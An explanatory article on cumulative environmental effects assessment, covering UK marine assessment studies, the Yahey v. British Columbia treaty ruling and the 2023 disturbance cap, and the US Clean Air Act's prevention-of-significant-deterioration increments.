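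One study's best example is a stream where fish are unharmed as long as 30 per cent of the normal flow remains in dry periods. One project wants to take 40 per cent of the flow and another wants 35 per cent. Either alone would leave at least 60 per cent, so each applicant can truthfully report no effect on the fish. Together they would leave 25 per cent, which would devastate the fish. Companies usually did an ordinary assessment first and then added a chapter on cumulative effects. If that chapter leaves out effects that the ordinary assessment found insignificant, it misses the combined effect of the two withdrawals.

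Monitoring would not help either, because the fish would look healthy after the first project opened. In the valley with a limit of 100 units, by contrast, officials could measure the rise from each factory. The example is strongest when the two applications arrive close together, because if the first project were already drawing water, a careful second applicant would notice that only 60 per cent of the flow was left.

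British researchers have found the same mistake in real documents. Later researchers cite Cooper and Sheate's 2002 review of UK statements for the finding that unclear definitions of "cumulative effects" lead to inconsistent practice. *Obligations and aspirations* (Willsteed, Jude and colleagues, 2018) scored the statements for nine of Britain's largest planned offshore wind farms on 21 criteria, each from 1 (very weak) to 4 (very strong). A panel of six experts checked the scores. The table below gives some of the averages.

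| What the statement should do | Average score |
|---|---|
| Describe the area that the wind farm's own effects would reach | 3.7 |
| Apply a systematic method | 3.4 |
| Follow a clear process in judging significance | 1.8 |
| Consider uncertainty explicitly | 1.6 |
| Document the present condition of the species and habitats | 1.2 |
| Document their future condition without the wind farm | 1.0 |
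| Assess different kinds of stress from the wind farm and other activities together | 1.0 |

A score of 1.0 means that all nine statements got the lowest possible mark. The developers had followed a procedure but had not done the calculation that would make the assessment cumulative. They added effects of the same kind, such as pile-driving noise from two wind farms, but did not combine different kinds, such as noise and lost habitat. They also seemed to assume that several minor effects could never add up to a larger one, as the two applicants on the stream might. Willsteed and colleagues looked at seabed life, fish and shellfish, so the statements may have treated birds or whales better.

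*Same Space, Different Standards* (Hague and colleagues, 2022) did cover whales, dolphins and seals. It used 13 of the same criteria to score 93 British assessments from 2009 to 2019, across 11 marine industries. The average score was 24.9 on a scale from 13 to 52. Of the assessments, 75 per cent were weak or very weak, and 71 per cent relied on professional opinion alone to judge the significance of the effects. None formally assessed how different effects might interact, although 15 mentioned that they could.

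Scores differed widely between industries. Large wind farms averaged 35.2 and devoted about 24 pages to cumulative effects on marine mammals. Fish farms averaged 14.6, barely above the minimum, and devoted about a sixth of a page. Hague and colleagues caution that regulators usually ask for less detail on smaller projects, so a low-scoring document may have met every requirement. But these lower requirements also mean that small projects, the ones cumulative assessment is supposed to catch, get the least analysis.

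Scores for cables, wind, tidal and wave projects improved by 1.6 to 2.5 points a year, which is fast on a 39-point range. Scores for fish farms, harbours, and oil and gas fields did not change significantly. Hague and colleagues suggest that the newer industries were under more pressure to improve and had worked together on guidance.

In the American sample, Rutherford and colleagues found that the Bureau of Land Management consistently analysed cumulative effects on air quality in more detail than effects on other resources. A likely reason is that national standards and a network of monitors give officials a limit and a running total for air, while they usually have neither for sage or elk.

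### Whether the assessments changed anything

Scoring documents doesn't show a reviewer whether they influenced decisions, since officials may have ignored an excellent analysis or stopped a harmful project partly because of a poor one.

The UK's Office for Environmental Protection reports a 2016 study in which 13 per cent of respondents thought environmental impact assessment had led to extensive changes in project planning. Another 42 per cent thought it had mainly led to limited changes, and about 2 per cent thought it had no effect. Just over 4 per cent thought it had led developers to adopt the best environmental option. These are opinions about impact assessment as a whole, and the assessment of cumulative effects may have had much less influence.

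The most direct attempt at an answer is a 2026 preprint, *Cumulative Effects as a Decision‑Forcing Analysis*. It examines whether six major, contested federal projects in the United States between 1962 and 2025 would have ended differently without a cumulative analysis. It compares each project's direct effects with those of similar projects that the government had approved, then traces the role of the cumulative analysis through impact statements, agency decisions, court opinions and later events.

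In all six cases the direct effects resembled those of approved projects, so an agency that looked only at direct effects could plausibly have approved all six. In five, an analysis of cumulative effects, such as contamination across a watershed or the development a project would bring, provided the basis for refusing, cancelling or substantially restricting the project. In the sixth, nobody did such an analysis, and the project contributed to damage across a river basin that later required extremely costly restoration. The article concludes that for projects of this kind cumulative analysis has been necessary but not sufficient for preventing large-scale harm.

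The word "necessary" is too strong for this evidence. The article deals only with projects whose cumulative effects greatly exceeded their direct ones, which is where the analysis was most likely to matter. None of its six cases involves an agency that did the analysis and approved the project anyway. The St George airport, which the FAA approved again after losing in court, might have been a useful comparison. Contested projects also run into lawsuits, protests and changes in price, and an official who has decided to refuse one for political reasons may cite the cumulative analysis because it is the safest legal ground. By the article's own account, the link between analysis and outcome is explicit in some cases and inferred in others. The six cases do show that a cumulative analysis can give an agency grounds to refuse a project that it would otherwise have had trouble refusing, but they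 can't show how often this happens.

A changed decision is not always a better one. Willsteed and colleagues report that concern about cumulative effects led to the refusal of one British offshore wind farm, possibly because the assessment was too cautious, and that uncertainty over how to do the assessments delayed some others by up to 42 months. Wind farms replace power stations that burn fossil fuels, so wrongly refusing one harms the environment as well as costing money.

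Nelson and Shirley argue that these provisions can be useful even when the project goes ahead, because they expose harm from activities that no law controls. They cite the assessment of an Australian coal mine in the habitat of an endangered finch, which drew attention to how other laws had failed to limit the land clearing that caused the bird's decline. That was an ordinary impact assessment, and their claim that a cumulative one would expose such failures more reliably is plausible but untested.

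There is even less evidence about the environment itself. Apart from the preprint, none of these studies followed a resource after the decision to see whether it fared better. The American retreat from cumulative review may create a chance to do so. Paterson (2026) argues in *After Cumulative Effects* that the Seven County ruling replaced a test of what is foreseeable with a test of what falls within an agency's jurisdiction. If some agencies keep cumulative review and others drop it, researchers could compare similar projects under each, though they would need records that many agencies do not keep. Official support for the research has also shrunk. EPA had asked the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, to report on the state of cumulative impact assessment. The Trump administration cancelled the project before the final edit, according to *We (Still) Have the Science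 on Cumulative Impacts*, an account by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group.

### Nelson's four functions and the recurring failures

Most of these studies find the same causes of failure. Nelson's book *Regulating a Thousand Cuts* (2025) names four functions that any rules for cumulative harm must perform, and the causes can be grouped by function. Officials need a clear concept of what they are protecting and the condition it should be in. They need information about it and the threats to it. They have to intervene to keep the total harm within an acceptable range, and governments and other parties have to coordinate all of this.

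Most resources have no known threshold. Duinker and Greig point to the cod of the north Atlantic, which fishing pushed into a state from which it is difficult to recover. Finding such a threshold beforehand takes research over larger areas and longer periods than any single applicant can manage. Assessors sometimes instead ask local people what level of harm they would accept. That may work for noise or a view, but it can't establish how much water a fish needs.

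The baseline is the other conceptual problem, because it already includes past damage. Blakley and Russell (2019), in *Trends, Issues and Insights in Cumulative Effects Assessment*, reviewed 171 academic papers from 2008 to 2018 and reported complaints that practitioners each choose their own baseline because they lack guidance. Specialists disagree about how much the past matters. Duinker and Greig think studying it is useful only for learning how a resource responds, because nobody can undo what earlier projects did. Nelson and Shirley want assessors to choose a historical baseline openly, because the choice reveals what condition they consider acceptable. Duinker and Greig are right about prediction, which has to start from the present, but someone deciding how much more harm to allow also needs to know how much has already happened.

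In Canada and Britain the applicant normally pays for the study. Sinclair, Doelle and Duinker (2016) write in *Looking Up, Down, and Sideways* that some people see the cumulative part as merely an irritant on the way to finishing a project's assessment. Duinker and Greig accept that a company may reasonably ask why it should have to study its neighbours' future projects. Even a company willing to do so may be unable to get the information it needs. Assessors of the Cheviot coal mine in Alberta could not obtain other developers' plans, and Blakley and Russell report the same difficulty among competing energy companies.

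Past assessments can also be hard to find. Hague and colleagues found that the British government's planning website removes a project's documents five years after the decision. For oil and gas fields, the regulator soon replaces the full assessment with a summary of one to four pages. A later applicant who wants to add up the effects of all projects may therefore have to ask rival companies for documents the government once published.

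Duinker and Greig describe a power station that would draw water from a river, warm it and kill some of its fish. Pollution from upstream and crowds of weekend anglers also threaten the fish. The official who decides on the power station usually has no power over the polluters or anglers, and so can only refuse or restrict the newest applicant, which may be adding the smallest share of the harm. Doing so while everyone else carries on is hard to defend as fair, so the marginal project tends to go through even when the assessment is good.

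*Regulatory Intervention* (Nelson, 2025) describes rules that avoid this by tying each contributor's duties to the total. If polluters must together meet an air quality limit, each has to do more as their number grows. A rule that only requires every factory to fit a particular filter does not tighten in this way. Governments can also offset new harm, restore old damage or help people cope. In California, for example, public money can pay to deepen household wells that have run dry, which lets farms keep pumping groundwater but does not help the plants and animals that depend on it. Nelson considers reducing harm at its source the most reliable approach, though usually the most burdensome for those who cause it.

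**Coordination.** In the British marine study, the legal wording is identical or nearly so for nine of the 11 industries, yet industry alone accounted for 54 per cent of the variation in scores. Different regulators oversee different industries, and Hague and colleagues think they may interpret the same words differently. A porpoise may swim past both a fish farm and a wind farm, but only the wind farm's developer is likely to have studied their combined effects in any depth.

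### Regional and strategic assessment

Many specialists want cumulative effects assessed at a broader level than the individual project. A regional assessment covers all activities in an area such as a river catchment, and a strategic assessment examines a plan or policy before anyone proposes particular projects. Duinker and Greig would have preferred to scrap project-level cumulative assessment and make governments responsible for regional studies. They thought this impractical at the time because the law required project-level assessments and Canada had too few regional plans to assess. They proposed relieving small projects of most of the work and charging applicants who used the regional results a share of the cost.

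The best direct support for broader assessments comes from Rutherford and colleagues, who found that the Bureau of Land Management's broader analyses explained their methods and scope, and cited sources, more often than its site-specific reviews did. Many of the site-specific reviews "tier" to a broader one, meaning they rely on an analysis already done for a larger area or programme. Blakley and Russell report that regional assessment of mining in Australia has begun to replace a mine-by-mine approach now recognised as ineffective. They also cite researchers who argue that a project covered by a good strategic framework should need its own cumulative assessment only if it departs from that framework.

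A regional study can help with several of the failures above. A government can require data from every company in the catchment, pay for research into thresholds and spread the cost over many projects. It can also consider all six factories in the valley before the first one applies.

But broader assessments also have problems. A German study that Blakley and Russell cite found that planners lacked the knowledge and methods to deal with cumulative effects in strategic assessments. Willsteed and colleagues add that such assessments often start from the plan's effects instead of from everything that affects the resource. They also say that regional assessments fit the science better than project assessments but have a weaker link to decisions.

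One example of that weak link is the Oak Ridges Moraine, an ecologically sensitive area in southern Ontario. Planners worked on a framework for analysing cumulative effects there at the regional, subregional and project levels, but Duinker and Greig report that nobody put it into practice. A regional study constrains officials only if some law makes them act on it. In British Columbia, a treaty eventually provided that constraint in Yahey v. British Columbia (2021).

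## Yahey v. British Columbia and limits set by treaty rights

The Blueberry River First Nations are an Indigenous community, mostly of Dane-zaa descent, in north-eastern British Columbia. In 2015 they sued the province over the combined effect of industry on the land where they hunt, trap and fish. Earlier Canadian cases on infringed treaty rights had each concerned a single permit, law or regulation. Hamilton and Ettinger (2023), in *The Future of Treaty Interpretation in Yahey v British Columbia*, describe this case as the first to consider explicitly whether cumulative development can breach a treaty. In *Yahey v. British Columbia* (2021), Justice Emily Burke of the Supreme Court of British Columbia ruled that cumulative development had breached the community's treaty.

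### Treaty 8 and the land taken up

The Crown, meaning the Canadian state, made Treaty 8 with several Indigenous peoples in 1899, and Blueberry's ancestors joined it the next year. The treaty covers about 840,000 square kilometres. It gave the signatories the right to keep hunting, trapping and fishing throughout that area, except on land "taken up from time to time" for settlement, mining, lumbering, trading or other purposes. The Crown's negotiators also promised orally that people would be as free to hunt and fish as if they had never signed. Canada's constitution has protected treaty rights since 1982, but the treaty did not state how much land the government could take up.

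Blueberry's claim covered 38,000 square kilometres, an area slightly smaller than Switzerland, above a large gas field called the Montney. The Alaska Highway opened the area to industry in the 1940s. The province then approved farms, logging, hydroelectric works, roads, pipelines and wells, usually one at a time and through different offices. Well approvals rose sharply after 2003, and by January 2016 the area had 19,974 wells, 36 per cent of them active.

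Blueberry received about $18 million from the province between 2006 and 2013 under agreements on oil and gas. Blueberry ended the agreements largely because the province was not responding to its concerns about cumulative effects. Giltrow (2022), in *Court Remedy Enables Reconciliation*, writes that Blueberry had been warning the government about those effects for more than 20 years. Giltrow was one of Blueberry's lawyers, but the province's files contain many of the warning letters.

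### How much of the territory was disturbed

The court relied on two sets of maps. Blueberry commissioned an atlas in 2016, made almost entirely from provincial data. The province, several First Nations and industry then worked together on a second dataset, completed in 2018.

| Share of the claim area | 2016 atlas | 2018 joint dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Within 250 metres of a disturbance | 73% | 85% |
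| Within 500 metres of a disturbance | 84% | 91% |

The later dataset also counted trails, recreation sites and communities, so the increase does not measure two years of development. In the atlas, industry physically occupied only 13 per cent of the area. The much larger figures include a margin around each road, well or patch of felled forest, because noise, smell and traffic reach beyond the cleared ground and many animals keep their distance.

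The province objected that the maps included projects it had approved but companies had not built, and that people can still hunt in a clear-cut. Its expert also showed that the results depended on the size of the squares used to divide the area. Blueberry's expert had found oil or gas features in 91 per cent of squares five kilometres wide. The province's expert used smaller squares and found such features in 56 per cent. She agreed in court that both results were correct. Justice Burke gave the objections little weight because the data came from the province, whose witnesses called the joint dataset the best available. The atlas also showed that less than 14 per cent of the area was still intact forest, compared with 60 per cent of British Columbia as a whole.

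### Caribou, wolves and moose

Unlike most of the other evidence before the court, the evidence on caribou included a scientific limit on total disturbance. Environment Canada, the federal environment department, uses a threshold of 35 per cent of a herd's range. At that level of disturbance, a herd has about a 60 per cent chance of sustaining itself, so it still faces a considerable risk of decline.

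Three caribou herds use parts of the claim area. One expert calculated that people had disturbed about 87 per cent of the Chinchaga herd's range, and 93 per cent of the part inside the claim area. The figures for the Graham and Pink Mountain herds were 38 and 37 per cent, just over the limit. Researchers estimated the Chinchaga herd at 483 animals in 2004 and 250 in 2010. A 2016 survey counted 194, which is a minimum because it includes only the animals spotted. Blueberry's members had stopped hunting caribou because so few were left.

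The province blamed wolves for the caribou deaths, and the experts agreed that wolves were probably the main direct cause. But industry helps to explain why the wolves are there. Shrubs and young trees grow where companies have felled old forest, and they attract moose and deer. Wolves follow these animals, travel easily along roads and exploration lines, and kill the caribou they come across. Caribou also avoid felled patches by up to 5.5 kilometres, far more than the court's 250-metre margin. Justice Burke found that the province's explanation covered only the immediate cause of each animal's death.

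The moose evidence was weaker. Moose numbers were stable or rising in some heavily farmed areas, where there are fewer predators, and falling in one mountain area with little industry. In a central part of Blueberry's territory, however, a government survey estimated that there were about 1,400 moose on land that could support 5,300, and identified habitat change as the likely main cause.

The province replied that moose had been unusually plentiful in the mid-twentieth century, when the government was killing wolves, and were now returning to a natural level. With that natural level as the baseline, the decline would count as a recovery. But the province raised this theory only in its closing argument, without putting it to any expert. Wolf control had also ended at least ten years before Blueberry's members noticed the fall in moose.

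### How much loss breaks a treaty

In *Mikisew Cree First Nation v. Canada* (2005), the Supreme Court of Canada wrote that a First Nation could sue for infringement if the Crown took up so much land that "no meaningful right to hunt" remained. Relying on this sentence, the province argued that Blueberry had to prove it had no such right left, and could not, because its members still hunted. One member had shot six moose on five trips between 2009 and 2015. When Blueberry's chief said that his family could no longer enjoy 80 per cent of its trapline in peace, the province answered that 20 per cent was left.

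Blueberry said that this method measured how much remained above zero. It wanted the court to start from what was promised in 1900 and ask how much had been lost.

Justice Burke largely agreed with Blueberry. She noted that the 2005 case was about a failure to consult over a road, so the judges had not needed to decide how much loss amounts to an infringement. Other decisions had used tests between any interference and the complete loss of a right. She also thought a test of total loss made no sense as a safeguard, because a court could step in only when there was nothing left to protect. Her test was whether Blueberry's rights had been "significantly or meaningfully diminished" when viewed as part of its way of life.

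That test differs from a marginal criterion in two ways. The court compared the land with what the treaty had promised, so past damage counted against the province instead of becoming part of the baseline. And Blueberry did not have to show that any particular well or logging permit was unlawful. Everyone had expected some land to be taken up, so the treaty did not require the landscape to stay as it was in 1900, but it did limit the province's power to take land.

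The effect on a treaty right also depends on the territory it is measured against. In the 2005 case, Alberta pointed out that the road would take up only 23 of the 840,000 square kilometres covered by the treaty. The Supreme Court of Canada rejected that comparison because a hunter who loses a trapline cannot move to another nation's land. It measured the right against each nation's traditional territory instead.

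The test sets no numerical threshold. Justice Burke said that the decision was not a mathematical exercise, and she weighed maps and wildlife studies alongside members' accounts of foul-smelling air, felled traplines and water they were now afraid to drink. She could therefore find that 85 per cent was too much without deciding whether 50 per cent would have been. This approach suits a promise about a way of life, which no single measurement captures. But an official considering another application can learn from the ruling only that the limit is somewhere below the present level.

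### Why no office refused

The province also argued that it already managed cumulative effects. Its evidence took up much of the trial and ended up helping Blueberry.

A gas company first needed a tenure, the right to the gas under a piece of land, from the energy ministry. It then needed a permit from the Oil and Gas Commission to clear the ground and drill. The ministry repeatedly told Blueberry that selling a tenure could not infringe Blueberry's treaty rights, because a tenure alone did not allow anyone to disturb the surface. It said the Commission would deal with any effects later. The Commission, however, treated the sale as a sign that the government had already approved development there in principle. Justice Burke compared Blueberry's position to the novel *Catch-22*.

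The Commission consulted Blueberry about each application separately. A company could apply for one well with a full consultation, then add more wells at the same site for which Blueberry only received notice. In one case a company applied to clear land, and it became apparent only later that the company wanted to build a gas processing plant there. A consultant checked that application with the Commission's tool for cumulative effects and found no sign that the project would add to them. The Commission had refused one project in its history, in 2009, and had never refused one because of treaty rights, habitat or cumulative effects.

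The province had known about the gap for years. In 2011 its Forest Practices Board, an independent watchdog, reported that methods for assessing cumulative effects existed but that there was "no one to tell", because no official had the power to act on the combined effects. The province started work on a cumulative effects framework around then and approved one in 2016. By the summer of 2020 it had finished only one of the first four assessments, the one on grizzly bears. The framework also set no limits on development. Asked by a lawyer whether it had established thresholds by 2014, the official who had overseen it said that it had not and "never does".

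Researchers found the same failings in Canadian assessments generally. Under an assessment law, Blueberry could have asked for a better study, but here the province's failure to control cumulative effects itself breached the treaty.

### The court's order

Justice Burke declared that the province had breached the treaty and infringed Blueberry's rights. She ruled that the province could no longer authorise activities that added to the breach, and that both sides had to negotiate enforceable ways of assessing and managing cumulative effects. She suspended the ban for six months to give them time to negotiate. Existing permits stayed valid, since Blueberry had not asked her to cancel them.

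A Canadian government can sometimes justify infringing a treaty right, for example by showing that it had a compelling purpose, gave the right proper priority and infringed it as little as possible. The province raised this defence in its pleadings but did not argue it at the end of the trial, and Justice Burke thought it would have been hard to prove on the evidence. Another government might argue it better, so the limit is less firm than this result suggests.

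The province decided not to appeal, according to the news report *B.C. government, Blueberry River First Nations reach land management agreement*. That gave Blueberry a quicker result, but it left the test as one trial judge's view, which courts in other provinces may consider but need not follow.

### The 2023 agreement and its cap

The ruling held up most new approvals in an area that the BC Energy Regulator's *BRFN Implementation Agreement Technical Workshop* puts at about 4 per cent of the province. Blueberry River First Nations and the province reached a first agreement in October 2021. According to the Government of British Columbia's *Initial agreement between Blueberry River First Nations and the Province of BC*, it created a $35 million fund for restoring land and cleared 195 of the projects that the province had approved before the ruling but companies had not begun. British Columbia's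 gas production kept rising, partly because companies already held unused approvals.

The main agreement followed in January 2023 and set up a $200 million fund to restore land by June 2025. Bennett Jones' *Blueberry River First Nation Treaty 8 First Nations and Province of BC* reports that Blueberry would also receive $87.5 million and possibly a share of gas revenue. Fasken's *BC agreement with Blueberry River and other nations reopen land to development* (2023) describes protection for particularly valuable areas, royalty deductions for companies that restore land, and a cap on new disturbance. The cap allowed oil and gas companies to disturb 750 hectares a year.

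The cap set a numerical limit, which the judgment had not done. Officials now had to divide a fixed amount of land disturbance among companies, so one company's road left less for the others. The cap also rewards companies for disturbing less ground per well. Modern horizontal drilling can put up to 40 wells on one site, whereas older methods usually needed a site for each well.

The cap has two weaknesses as a protection for wildlife. It limits the yearly addition and not the total, so disturbance can keep growing unless restoration keeps pace. It is also set in hectares of cleared ground, which are a poor measure of harm because long, thin clearings do far more damage than compact ones of the same area. If companies used all 750 hectares for straight roads 20 metres wide, they would build 375 kilometres of road, and about 19,500 hectares would lie within 250 metres of it. The effect would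 be smaller where roads cross land that is already disturbed.

Restoration is also slow. Caribou depend on old forest and the lichen that grows there, which money cannot replace by 2025. The fund can pay to close roads and replant exploration lines, which should make travel harder for wolves within a few years, but a herd that has fallen from 483 to about 200 may die out before the new trees are old.

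The agreement did not end the disputes. Other Treaty 8 nations use some of the same land, and four of them reached their own agreements with the province that January. Two of them, Doig River and Halfway River, later went to court over Blueberry's agreement because it affected land they share. In 2024 Blueberry sued again, arguing that the province's plan for gas development in the Gundy area broke the agreement. A cap agreed by two parties can settle matters between them without deciding how several nations with rights to the same land should share what remains.

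### Similar claims and the cost of bringing them

Mondaq's *BC Supreme Court declares breach of Treaty 8 for cumulative effects* noted that First Nations were already pursuing similar cases across Canada. The Beaver Lake Cree had sued over oil, gas and other development in Alberta in 2008. In *Anderson v. Alberta* (2022), the Supreme Court of Canada considered whether governments should help pay for that lawsuit. It held that a First Nation with some money may still qualify for help if it needs that money for more pressing things, and sent the question back to a lower court. Duncan's First Nation, a Treaty 8 community, sued Alberta in 2022. In 2023, ten First Nations in Ontario sued under a different treaty over development.

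MLT Aikins' *Blueberry River First Nations Implementation Agreement* suggests that the 2023 agreement gives governments and First Nations a way to settle such claims without a trial. Governments have more reason to negotiate now that one has lost in court, but a province that expects a case to take 15 years may still prefer to wait.

Blueberry's own case shows how development can continue while a claim waits for trial. It filed its claim in March 2015 and tried twice to stop new development until the trial. According to Hamilton and Ettinger (2021), the first application concerned 15 timber licences covering about 17 square kilometres, or 0.04 per cent of the claim area. The judge refused it because dealing with the problem project by project was not in the public interest. Blueberry then asked for a much broader halt. In 2017 Justice Burke accepted that the harm was irreparable but found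 that the balance of convenience favoured the province, seemingly because so broad a halt would be too disruptive. The province went on issuing permits.

The trial took 160 days between May 2019 and November 2020. The written arguments ran to about 2,000 pages, and Blueberry needed a separate ruling in 2020 to avoid paying daily hearing fees to the government it was suing, according to the University of Saskatchewan's *Yahey v British Columbia, 2020 BCSC 278*. The judgment came more than six years after Blueberry filed its claim.

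Most people harmed by many small projects could not have brought this case. Blueberry had a constitutional right to use a particular area in a particular way, a government that owed it a duty, and a community able to keep the case going for years. A town downwind of twenty factories usually has none of these. A court can enforce a treaty right against a government that has ignored every other warning, but only once the loss is large enough to prove, and by then the caribou may be beyond recovery. A limit that takes effect earlier has to be a number that officials check before issuing each permit.

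## Air quality increments: a ceiling on added pollution

Since the 1970s, American air law has capped the pollution that can be added in areas that already meet the national standards. This cap is called the increment, and officials must check it before they approve a large new plant under the prevention of significant deterioration (PSD) permit programme. Like a marginal criterion, the increment is measured from a baseline, but it covers all additions together, so ten small plants can use it up just as one large plant can.

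### From a court order to the 1977 amendments

The Clean Air Act of 1970 required states to bring dirty air down to the national standards, but it set no explicit rule for air that was already cleaner. EPA at first did nothing to stop states from letting industry pollute that air up to the standards. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, sued, and in Sierra Club v. Ruckelshaus (1972) a federal court in Washington held that the agency had to prevent significant deterioration of clean air. An appeals court affirmed without an opinion, and in 1973 the Supreme Court split evenly, which left the ruling in place.

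EPA then had to create a programme that no statute described. It issued regulations in December 1974, and Congress wrote a modified version into the Act in August 1977. Judge Henderson (2007) explains in *Environmental Defense v. Environmental Protection Agency* that Congress wanted to protect the air in national parks and other places where it was cleaner than the standards required, while allowing economic growth consistent with that protection. EPA explains in *Prevention of Significant Deterioration Basic Information* that the programme "does not prevent sources from increasing emissions".

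The programme applies to large new plants and to major expansions of existing ones. "Large" generally means able to emit at least 250 tons of a pollutant a year, or 100 tons for listed types such as oil refineries. The owner must install the best available pollution controls, with some allowance for cost, and must show that the plant will not cause pollution to exceed the national standard or the increment.

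### Baseline plus increment

Officials set a local ceiling by adding the increment to the baseline concentration, which is the level of pollution in an area when the first large plant there submits a complete permit application. If the national standard is lower, it applies instead.

The size of the increment depends on the type of area. Congress put large national parks and wilderness areas in Class I, which has the smallest increments, and other clean areas in Class II. States and tribes can move land into Class III to attract industry, but none has done so. The table gives the increments for sulphur dioxide and PM2.5 (particles up to 2.5 micrometres across) in micrograms per cubic metre, taken from the Code of Federal Regulations' *Prevention of significant deterioration of air quality*.

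| Pollutant and averaging period | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| PM2.5, annual | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| PM2.5, 24 hours | 2 | 9 | 18 |
| Sulphur dioxide, annual | 2 | 20 | 40 |
| Sulphur dioxide, 24 hours | 5 | 91 | 182 |
| Sulphur dioxide, 3 hours | 25 | 512 | 700 |

Nitrogen dioxide and the coarser particles known as PM10 also have increments, but ozone, carbon monoxide and lead do not. The regulations allow each 3-hour or 24-hour increment to be exceeded once a year at any one place.

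The increments are essentially shares of the national standards. For nitrogen dioxide, EPA copied the proportions that Congress had used for sulphur dioxide and particles: 2.5 per cent of the standard in Class I, 25 per cent in Class II and 50 per cent in Class III. In 1990 an appeals court told the agency to reconsider, because a pollutant with mild effects on health might severely damage a wilderness and so need a smaller increment. EPA kept the same numbers in 2005, and Henderson's court upheld them. A Class II increment therefore reflects a judgement about how much growth to allow, not a measurement of the point at which pollution starts to harm a lake or forest.

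### Three plants under one ceiling

Suppose a Class II county has a 24-hour PM2.5 baseline of 15. The increment is 9, so the local ceiling is 24, below the national standard of 35. Three companies apply for permits, one after another.

| Application | Adds | Level after it | Increment left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | | 15 | 9 |
| Plant A | 4 | 19 | 5 |
| Plant B | 3 | 22 | 2 |
| Plant C, first design | 3 | 25 | Over by 1, so no permit |
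| Plant C, with better filters | 2 | 24 | 0 |

The example assumes that all three plants affect the same spot on the same days. In a real application, engineers model the effect at many points, and the outcome depends on the worst one.

When Plant D applies, the county's air is still 11 below the national standard, but Plant D cannot get a permit until someone else's emissions fall. That could happen if another factory closes, the state orders cuts, or Plant D's owner arranges an offset. EPA makes an exception for contributions below a "significant impact level", which it considers too small to count. If the baseline were 30 instead of 15, the baseline plus the increment would be 39, so the national standard of 35 would apply and the three plants would have had only 5 to share.

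Unlike the valley's threshold, the increment requires each applicant to count the pollution that earlier ones have added. But unless the state reserves some of the allowed increase for later, it is available first come, first served, which gives companies a reason to hurry. Stensvaag (2005), in *Preventing Significant Deterioration Under the Clean Air Act*, describes two companies that both want to process oil shale in the Rocky Mountains. The first to get a permit may welcome a ceiling that is too low, because it shuts out the other.

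### Which emissions count

For each pollutant, emissions growth starts to count against the increment on one date for large plants and another for small sources. Large plants count from a national "major source baseline date", which is 6 January 1975 for sulphur dioxide and PM10, 8 February 1988 for nitrogen dioxide and 20 October 2010 for PM2.5. Growth at small sources counts from an area's "minor source baseline date", the date of the first complete permit application there. Emissions from new workshops, farms and traffic before that date become part of the baseline.

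Suppose a large cement works began construction in March 2011, a small workshop opened nearby in 2014, and the area's first application that could start the PM2.5 count arrived in 2016. The workshop is part of the baseline, but the cement works uses up increment even though it is older. An identical workshop opened in 2017 would also use up increment.

The count starts throughout every officially listed clean area where the first applicant would build, or where its plant would raise the annual concentration by at least 1 microgram per cubic metre (0.3 for PM2.5). These areas range from single towns to whole states. An application never starts the count in another state, but the applicant must still stay within the increments there.

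From then on, almost any rise in emissions uses up increment, including a rise from heavier traffic or longer hours at an old factory. Emission cuts and plant closures free it up again. States may exclude from the count construction dust, new sources outside the United States and, for up to five years, certain fuel changes caused by the federal government.

EPA generally counts what a plant actually emits, normally averaged over two years, not the most it could lawfully emit. The agency argued that counting emissions that are allowed but don't occur would block new plants because of violations that would probably never happen. But it accepted that many old sources emit less than the rules allow and could emit more without a new review. If new plants have used up the increment in the meantime, such an increase pushes pollution over the ceiling without anyone applying for a permit. Officials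 reduce this risk by presuming that a plant with its own specific limits emits as much as those limits allow.

### Models instead of monitors

EPA relies on emissions records and computer models, rather than periodic air measurements, to estimate how much pollution has increased since the baseline date. EPA's *Prevention of Significant Deterioration New Source Review* (2007) describes the usual steps. The applicant models the area where its plant would have a significant effect, lists the other sources that affect that area, and estimates how much their emissions have changed since the baseline date. A model then converts those changes and the new plant's emissions into a rise in concentration, which officials compare with the increment.

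EPA's first reason for using models is that monitors cannot measure pollution from an unbuilt plant. That justifies modeling for the permit application, but not after the plant opens. The second part of Stensvaag's *Preventing Significant Deterioration Under the Clean Air Act* (2006) points out that states also use models to set emission limits under the national standards, then use monitors to check whether the air complies.

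EPA's better argument is that a monitor cannot separate emissions that count toward the increment from those that do not. In Stensvaag's example, the annual PM10 level has risen from a baseline of 20 to 30, and the Class II increment is 17. Judging by the monitor, sources have used 10 of the 17, but if 6 of those 10 came from excluded emissions, only 4 count. Excluding those 6 also raises the actual ceiling on the PM10 people breathe from 37 to 43.

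Craig Oren, a legal scholar whose 1988 article Stensvaag cites, added that air quality changes with the weather, so officials would have to choose which day's or year's readings to use. The national standards have the same problem, which their averaging rules address.

### Baselines set by chance

Stensvaag, a law professor at the University of Iowa, based his study on the statute, EPA's rules and notices, and published decisions. He did not try to read the hundreds of permit files held by state agencies, so his evidence is stronger on what the rules allow states to do than on how often officials decided permits correctly.

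The rules set an area's baseline when the first large plant there applies for a permit, and no official controls when that happens. EPA tried to avoid this in 1978 by using a single national date, 7 August 1977. Its lawyer warned that without one, five small sources built in one clean area would count against the increment while five built at the same time in another would not, just because a large plant had applied earlier in the first area. In Alabama Power v. Costle (1979), the federal appeals court in Washington struck down the single date. The court found that Congress had known about this oddity and accepted it because the first applicant would supply the air measurements for the baseline.

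Stensvaag compares the result to flashbulbs going off at a rock concert. Suppose PM2.5 in the county rises by 0.5 a year. If the first application arrives when the level is 15, the ceiling is 24, but if it arrives ten years later, the ceiling is 29. Residents would have 5 micrograms less protection because no large company applied sooner.

Where the air is improving, a later date gives a stricter ceiling, as happened with nitrogen dioxide in some cities because vehicle emissions fell between 1980 and 1988. Once set, the date stands even if the company withdraws its application or the state refuses the permit. States can choose a fixed date if the result is no weaker than the federal rule, and they can change that date later. Wyoming set 1 January 1996 as the latest date on which the count could start, then moved it to 2001 with EPA's approval.

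### Redrawing the map to restart the count

States can also restart the count of added pollution. In 1980 EPA said they could ask it to divide large clean areas into smaller ones. If no large plant had significantly affected a new area, that area lost its baseline date until a new permit application set another.

Massachusetts, for example, was a single area for nitrogen dioxide, and its count of added pollution began in December 1988. In 1991 EPA approved dividing the state into 351 areas, one for each city and town. Applications had started the count in only four of them, so the count was reset in the other 347, and three years of added pollution there became part of a future baseline. EPA said in its notice that the change did not "increase the increment available in any area". The increment did stay the same, but a later count would add it to a higher starting level.

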